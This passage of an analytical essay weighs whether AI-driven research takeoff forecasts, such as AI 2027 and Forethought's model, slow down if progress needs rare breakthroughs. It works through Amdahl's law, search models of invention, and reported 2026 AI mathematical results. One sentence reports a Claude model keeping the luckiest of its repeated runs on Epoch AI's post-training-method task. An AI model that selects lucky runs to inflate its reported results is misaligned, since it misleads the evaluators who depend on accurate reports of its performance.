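Ho and colleagues assume that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so their estimate of the compute it saves rises only from 6.6-fold to 7.2-fold over a thousandfold increase in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues let the advantage grow with scale, but they have to extrapolate it from very small models. The constant effect seems the worse assumption, since direct comparisons show the advantage growing. Ho and colleagues also warn that their method can't reliably value single innovations, and that it may undervalue the Transformer if the design made it easier to use more compute.

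A single old breakthrough can also look like steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time but no new ideas. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. But the model is always twice as efficient as a Transformer without experts. A forecaster who uses the LSTM as a baseline could mistake the effect of more compute for the effect of ongoing research.

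It is difficult to tell whether small advances are running out. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018, and if anything a slight speed-up, which suggests that researchers had not run out of improvements that the Transformer made possible. But a widening lead for the Transformer over older designs would keep the measured trend going even without further improvements. Their test was also too weak to detect a moderate change.

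Percentages also cannot show how much credit a breakthrough deserves for the smaller advances that depend on it. Rotary position encodings count as a separate gain, but they would have had no use without the Transformer. If researchers had spent those years improving the LSTM instead, they might have found other advances, and nobody knows how much those would have helped.

Both studies cover only the main training run and stop at 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later move to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times the training compute, although such models need much more compute to run. By comparison, they attribute a combined 2.6-fold gain to mixture-of-experts and all the improvements they tested whose value doesn't depend on scale. That would make the move to reasoning models another rare idea with an outsized effect, which supports the breakthrough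 side. They conclude by suggesting that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures.

### What AI's mathematical results show

In his essay from early May 2026, Clark saw only preliminary signs of creativity in AI. One of his examples was a Gemini model that had worked on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, and the researchers considered one of them interesting.

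Later that month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that certain polynomial maps always have a polynomial inverse. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic then posted its own refutation, whose core algorithm a Claude model had found without human input.

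In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Tao had also recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

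These results make it hard to argue that AI can only refine existing knowledge. Quanta Magazine describes another of Alpöge's AI-assisted discoveries, a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist, though mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. An AI that keeps looking where experts have given up can evidently find things they miss. In August, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American that a problem about the distribution of primes had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's result seemed to provide.

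It is less clear how many of the ideas came from AI and whether any of them opens a new line of research. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search from an easier version of the problem to a case where two ideas could perhaps be combined, and that Claude came up with a crucial step near the end. Computers have checked the proof's 17 million lines of code, so it is correct. But Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version was more than 250,000 pages long. Until mathematicians understand the proof, nobody can say whether it contains new methods that others can use.

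The results are also evidence about research taste. Claude found its August result by accident while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says that Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them, so it seems to have recognised a worthwhile result that nobody had asked for. But people chose most of the famous problems. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, another mathematician suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. A conjecture also states exactly what would count as success, whereas an AI researcher looking for a better way to train models has no such statement.

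### When checking takes compute

A computer can check a machine-readable proof using very little compute, so an AI can try many bad ideas and keep the one that works. In AI research, testing an idea usually requires training a model. Suppose one in 10,000 of an AI's bold ideas is right. If each test takes a ten-thousandth of the compute of a main training run, testing 10,000 ideas takes as much compute as one main run. If each test takes a hundredth, it takes as much as 100 main runs. In that case, the company would have to choose among the ideas before testing them, and an AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it would choose.

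Sutskever's account of past breakthroughs suggests that testing new ideas may not take much compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom, used two GPUs. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he estimates is equivalent to roughly two GPUs today. If the next breakthrough is as easy to demonstrate, an AI that could invent it would not need an enormous amount of compute. Patel objected that researchers adopted the Transformer widely only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller at small scale, so a company with hundreds of promising small results would still need large runs to find the next Transformer among them.

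Claude Fable 5 has been tried on both kinds of problem. It found the Jacobian counterexample but produced no improvement on Epoch AI's task of inventing a post-training method. On that task it also kept the luckiest of its repeated runs, a kind of selection that can't get a false proof past a checker. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI research, because Epoch AI tested only one task and successes in mathematics get far more attention than failures.

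Some parts of AI research are much closer to mathematics. Computers can quickly time low-level code for AI chips and check its output, and AI already beats experts at optimizing it. Cunningham and Shetty report that Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 percent. Another system beat the best human version of a program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15 percent. But these gains are incremental. To find breakthroughs the way it finds proofs, AI would need a theory that predicts a design's performance at scale from its mathematics. Such theory exists for some training settings, including the learning rate, but not for whole designs.

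## How the forecast acceleration changes if breakthroughs are required

In the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) makes software progress 25 times as fast as people alone would. If this is right for incremental work, but progress also needs an occasional breakthrough, the overall acceleration depends on how much faster AI finds breakthroughs and on whether incremental work can continue without them. Nobody has measured either, so any calculation is only an illustration.

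### When progress has to wait

Suppose that in ten years of research without AI, people spend seven years refining their current methods and three years looking for a new one because they have run out of worthwhile refinements. If AI refines methods 25 times as fast but finds new ones no faster than people do, the refinement takes 3.4 months and the search still takes three years. The same progress then takes 3.3 years, so research goes about three times as fast overall.

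More generally, let f be the share of human-only research time that goes on waiting for breakthroughs, and let k be how many times faster breakthroughs arrive with AI. The overall speed-up is

1 / (f/k + (1 − f)/25)

This is Amdahl's law, with breakthroughs as the slow step.

| Share of time spent waiting (f) | Breakthroughs no faster (k = 1) | Weak response to effort (k = 2.6) | As fast as incremental work (k = 25) |
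|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 13.5 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 25 |

The middle column assumes that the rate of breakthroughs rises with research effort to the power 0.3. Doubling the effort then makes breakthroughs arrive only 23 percent faster, and 25 times the effort makes them arrive 2.6 times as fast.

Faster incremental work adds very little once breakthroughs are the constraint. *AI 2027* raises the multiplier for incremental work from 25 to 2,000 on the way to superintelligence. With f at 0.3 and k at 1, that increase raises the overall speed-up only from 3.0 to 3.3. If breakthroughs instead respond weakly to effort, the same increase raises the overall speed-up from 7 to about 32.

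A k of 1 is an extreme assumption because an SAR can, by definition, replace the best researchers, including those who find new methods. A k somewhat below 25 is easier to defend, because the lack of diversity among SARs may hurt the search for new methods more than it hurts routine work. Kokotajlo and Lifland already reduce their multiplier for this lack of diversity. If the harshest penalty in their range applied to breakthroughs, k would be about 13 and the overall speed-up about 20 with f at 0.3.

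The low values of k are more plausible if breakthroughs depend on something other than thinking. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute, and the next method may also look unremarkable until companies can train larger models. On the fixed hardware that *AI 2027* assumes, breakthroughs could then arrive more slowly than they do now. If they came half as fast, the overall speed-up would be 1.6.

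Progress is very uneven around these averages. If AI takes over just after a breakthrough, the company makes seven years' worth of refinements in 3.4 months and then no progress for three years. Anyone measuring the pace during those 3.4 months would find the full 25-fold speed-up.

The measurements from 2026 have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's November update implies that software was improving about twice as fast as it would without AI. If that is a long-run average, it roughly rules out an f of 0.5 with a k of 1, which would limit the speed-up to 2. If f is instead 0.3 and k is still 1, AI must already be speeding up incremental work 3.7-fold, and the overall speed-up can never exceed 3.3. But if 2026 was a year of refining a recent breakthrough, such as reasoning models, the measurement barely constrains f.

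### When breakthroughs only add to progress

Incremental work may never run out. In that case breakthroughs are a separate source of progress, and f is the share of human progress that comes from them. The overall speed-up is then a simple average:

f × k + (1 − f) × 25

With f at 0.3 and k at 1, this gives a multiplier of about 18. Losing the breakthroughs lowers AI's multiplier by less than a third, instead of removing almost all of it.

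The estimates of the Transformer's contribution to algorithmic progress, which range from 20 to 72 percent, can be used in this second formula. If breakthroughs come no faster than before, the overall speed-up is 20 at the lowest estimate and 8 at the highest. The estimates can't be used in the waiting formula because they measure a share of the gains, not how long researchers had to wait for them.

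The additive formula is probably a better guide to the first months of a takeoff than to what follows. A year at 25 times human speed uses up 25 years' worth of incremental improvements, and the Transformer had received only nine years of refinement by 2026. We don't know whether a single method has that much room for improvement. The longer the takeoff relies on existing methods, the more it should resemble the waiting case.

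### Breakthroughs as rare draws

Both formulas take k as given, but economists who model research as a search have worked out what k should depend on. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tried to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers draw techniques at random from a fixed distribution of quality, and producers use only the best technique so far. As that technique gets better, new draws are less likely to beat it, so improvements become rarer.

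This suits breakthroughs better than incremental AI research. A company normally trains its main model with one basic design, so finding the second-best design is worth little. It describes incremental research poorly because a company can combine dozens of small gains.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones, the economist whose 1995 equation most takeoff models use, proved a general rule for such searches. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. Jones compares this to weather records. If the climate is stable, the chance that today is the hottest of the last thousand days is one in a thousand.

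Suppose people have tried 10,000 bold ideas and test another 1,000 a year. They can expect about 0.1 breakthroughs in the next year, or roughly one a decade. If AI instead tests 100,000 ideas a year, it can expect 2.4 breakthroughs in its first year, 25 times as many as people would. But it can expect only 0.65 in the second year and 0.39 in the third, when people working at their old pace could have expected 0.08. By then AI's advantage has shrunk from 25-fold to fivefold, although it is still testing ideas a hundred times as fast.

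In the waiting formula, k is 100 throughout this example because AI does a century of human search each year. The slowdown comes from the human-only timeline, in which a century of search at a constant pace would also have produced only 2.4 breakthroughs. To keep finding breakthroughs at the same rate, AI would have to test more ideas each year.

The rule determines how often breakthroughs come, but their size depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good ideas become scarce. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, doubling the minimum quality always makes qualifying ideas four times as rare. In a normal distribution, each equal step up in quality makes ideas rarer by a larger factor than the last. The table compares the typical best idea in 100 draws with the typical best in 10,000.

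| Distribution of idea quality | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto with exponent 2 (multiples of the worst idea) | 13 | 133 | 10 |
| Lognormal, with σ = 1 (multiples of the median idea) | 12 | 47 | 3.8 |
| Exponential (multiples of the average idea) | 5.2 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Normal (standard deviations above average) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

A hundredfold increase in search makes the best idea ten times as good in the Pareto case. In the normal case it moves the best idea from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above average, and the next hundredfold increase would move it by less. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, which explains these models for general readers, gives the odds that a new draw improves on the current idea. They are one in two if the current idea is average, one in six if it is one standard deviation above average, and less than one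 in three million if it is five standard deviations above.

In the Pareto case, the best of K draws grows as K to the power 1 divided by the Pareto exponent. In the standard equation of takeoff models, software efficiency grows as cumulative research effort to the power 1/β, where β is the difficulty exponent. If each unit of effort produces one draw, the two curves are the same and the Pareto exponent equals β. A forecaster who applies the standard equation to breakthroughs therefore assumes a Pareto tail, probably without meaning to.

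The tail of idea quality also has to be extremely heavy. With research effort growing in step with software, progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if β, which for a Pareto tail equals the exponent, is below 1. A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, because a few enormous ideas outweigh all the others together. Forethought's median r of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of 0.83. With a lognormal tail, r would fall as the search went on. Even with the σ of 2 used earlier for the wide pool of ideas, r would be about 0.5 after 10,000 draws, which is too low for acceleration. But historical estimates of β mostly measure accumulated small gains, and Forethought's r includes an allowance for AI getting smarter, so neither is a measure of the tail that breakthroughs come from.

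Evidence from other fields is mixed. Kortum showed that when breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, steady growth requires a Pareto tail, since each new one must be a similar percentage improvement on the last. Patent counts fitted a constant rate when he wrote, as Americans received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones also uses a count of breakthrough patents (those unlike earlier patents but related to later ones), which rose more than 20-fold over about a century. If growth needs ever more breakthroughs to stay constant, each one must be worth less, which suggests a thinner tail. Changes in patent law make patent counts harder to compare over time, and nobody has a similar series for AI software.

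### What it takes to test an idea

Jones argues that progress can be steady even if idea quality follows a thin-tailed distribution, such as a normal one. New ideas often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of ideas. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, and twenty allow about a million. If the number of ingredients grows steadily, the number of recipes grows fast enough to offset the thin tail. On this view, a breakthrough helps partly by becoming an ingredient in later breakthroughs.

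Someone still has to evaluate new combinations of ideas. Weitzman (1998) argued in *Recombinant Growth* that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to process a flood of possible ideas into usable form. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with 100 starting ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred is useful, it becomes a new idea to pair with the others in the next round. After a few rounds, there are 153 million new pairs to test. If each test cost $1 million, all of US GDP in 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests.

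Jones answers that people reject most bad combinations at a glance and spend time only on the promising ones. His example is chess, where grandmasters often find the move that a computer picks after searching billions of positions. Takeoff models would call this ability research taste. His model gives steady growth from thin tails only because it assumes that this sorting uses no resources. If every combination had to be tested, progress would slow down. Better AI would only postpone the slowdown, since 266 ingredients already allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

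For AI research, that resource is experiment compute. Suppose a company sets aside the compute of ten main training runs a year for bold ideas. If each idea can be tested on a small model with a ten-thousandth of a main run's compute, the company can test 100,000 ideas a year, the AI pace in the earlier example. If each test takes a hundredth of a main run, it can test only 1,000, the human pace, however many AI researchers it has. So k is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second, with the same AI and the same distribution of ideas. Abundant search can therefore work even when breakthroughs are rare, but a thin tail or tests that use too much compute can prevent it from working.

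### How the takeoff models would have to change

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) suggests a way to include breakthroughs. Kortum leaves out the knowledge that one discovery contributes to others, but notes that a discovery could shift the whole distribution of techniques still to be found. A takeoff model could similarly include a limit on how far current methods can go. Software progress would slow as it approached the limit, and each breakthrough would raise the limit. The model would need two new numbers, the distance to the present limit and the rate at which breakthroughs arrive for a given amount of research. None of the published models has both.

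Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE both limit software progress, but the limit is for all possible software, not just for current methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that GATE's default limit is 10,000 times today's efficiency, which they consider far too low, and that Davidson's is a trillion times. GATE's low limit could represent the point where current methods run out, but nothing in the model can raise it. Davidson's model could treat the search for breakthroughs as a research task that no other task can replace and that AI automates last. His ranges include takeoffs of more than a decade, and his personal forecast allows for a sudden jump. But every simulation assumes that enough compute will let AI do every task, so the ranges don't cover the possibility that AI needs an idea that no amount of compute can supply.

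The simplest way to represent required breakthroughs in METR's eight-parameter model is to cap automation below 100 percent. If AI never took over the last 5 percent of research tasks, automation would raise research output by at most a factor of 1.8 at the model's central values, compared with 2.5 at 99 percent automation and 4 at 99.9 percent. These figures are still optimistic if the remaining tasks require breakthroughs, because the model assumes that moving everyone onto those tasks speeds them up. Varying β and the pace of automation within their published ranges delays the forecast by a few years at most, and those ranges don't include the case where AI never automates some tasks.

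Forethought's model leaves out both radical new paradigms and the possibility that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research. Forethought acknowledges that the model therefore understates the chances of both very fast and very slow outcomes. Its equations can be used to estimate the effect of an early stall. At the median values, software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which equals six and a half years of progress at the recent pace. If current methods allowed only 12 more doublings, the company would use them up in about nine months and then need a breakthrough. The paper's range doesn't cover this case, because its shortest distance to the limit is about 24 doublings.

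The *AI 2027* takeoff forecast would need separate multipliers for the two kinds of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that getting from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher would take 19 years of human-only work. If 30 percent of that time were spent waiting for breakthroughs that AI could not speed up, the step would take 5.9 years instead of 0.3, and the superintelligent researcher would arrive in mid-2033. Their 80 percent interval for its arrival runs to 2034, so it just covers this outcome. The interval extends that far because they are very unsure how many years people would need, although their simulation treats the multiplier as certain. If breakthroughs responded weakly to effort, the step would take about 1.8 years, and the arrival would fall well inside the interval.

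The earlier step, from superhuman coder to SAR, is less well covered. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30 percent chance that this gap is a scientific problem. In that case, a superhuman coder might not speed up the search for the missing idea at all, because its strength is in carrying out experiments. If so, the step would take years in nearly a third of cases, whereas their simulation finishes it within 0.95 years nine times out of ten. The FutureSearch forecasters they consulted had a longer upper estimate of 2.1 years.

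The AI Futures Model accounts for breakthroughs implicitly. Its β was chosen to reproduce progress since the 2010s, which included the Transformer and reasoning models, so β reflects the historical mixture of large and small ideas. The model would therefore need no change if AI sped up both kinds equally. Representing unequal speedups would require one equation for incremental progress towards a limit and another for the arrival of breakthroughs, each with its own response to taste and experiment throughput.

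In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo asks whether the forecast of when coding is automated should similarly represent new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend in AI's coding ability changes slope. He says current AI's limited ability to learn on the job and from little data might call for a new paradigm, but he isn't sure that automating AI research requires solving either problem. He expects such paradigm shifts to begin soon after automation has sped up research dramatically, which means a high k in the waiting formula.

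Even with long waits for breakthroughs, takeoff length would mostly stay within the model's wide range. But progress in the simulations slows gradually, whereas in a model with breakthroughs it would alternate between bursts and standstills. An observer could easily mistake a standstill for the end of the takeoff.

### If better taste helps breakthroughs most

All the low numbers come from assuming that breakthroughs speed up less than incremental work. Breakthroughs may speed up more, because finding a new method depends more on judgment than on labour, and in the fastest forecasts, judgment is the ability that improves most. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect some discoveries to be beyond human ability, and for those k has no upper limit.

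The simple model of selection used earlier for the limits of foresight supports this to some extent, because good judgment gains far more from a large pool of widely differing ideas than from a small pool of similar ones. If breakthroughs come from the first kind of pool and refinements from the second, the same improvement in taste helps far more with breakthroughs. Jones's account of combinations also supports this, since a researcher who can dismiss 99 hopeless recipes in 100 without testing them gets a hundred times as many draws from the same chips. AI's mathematical results in 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also make it hard to argue that AI can't produce original ideas.

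The effect on the forecast depends on which formula applies. If progress has to wait for breakthroughs 30 percent of the time, breakthroughs that arrive 100 times as fast raise the overall speed-up from 25 to 32, and instant ones raise it only to 36, because the refinements still take time. Slow breakthroughs could therefore lower the forecast much more than fast ones could raise it. If breakthroughs simply add to progress, the same 100-fold acceleration gives a speed-up of 47, with no upper limit as breakthroughs get faster, and slow breakthroughs would do less harm.

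There is little direct evidence that AI's judgment is best on breakthroughs. Breakthroughs are rare, so a company has few past examples to train AI on, and a new method makes some of what its researchers have learned obsolete. In Epoch AI's experiment on inventing a training method, Claude Fable 5.1 dropped the right idea after several disappointing results. Abandoning ideas that quickly would do more damage to the search for breakthroughs than to the tuning of a method that already works, because a breakthrough's value may not show in small tests.
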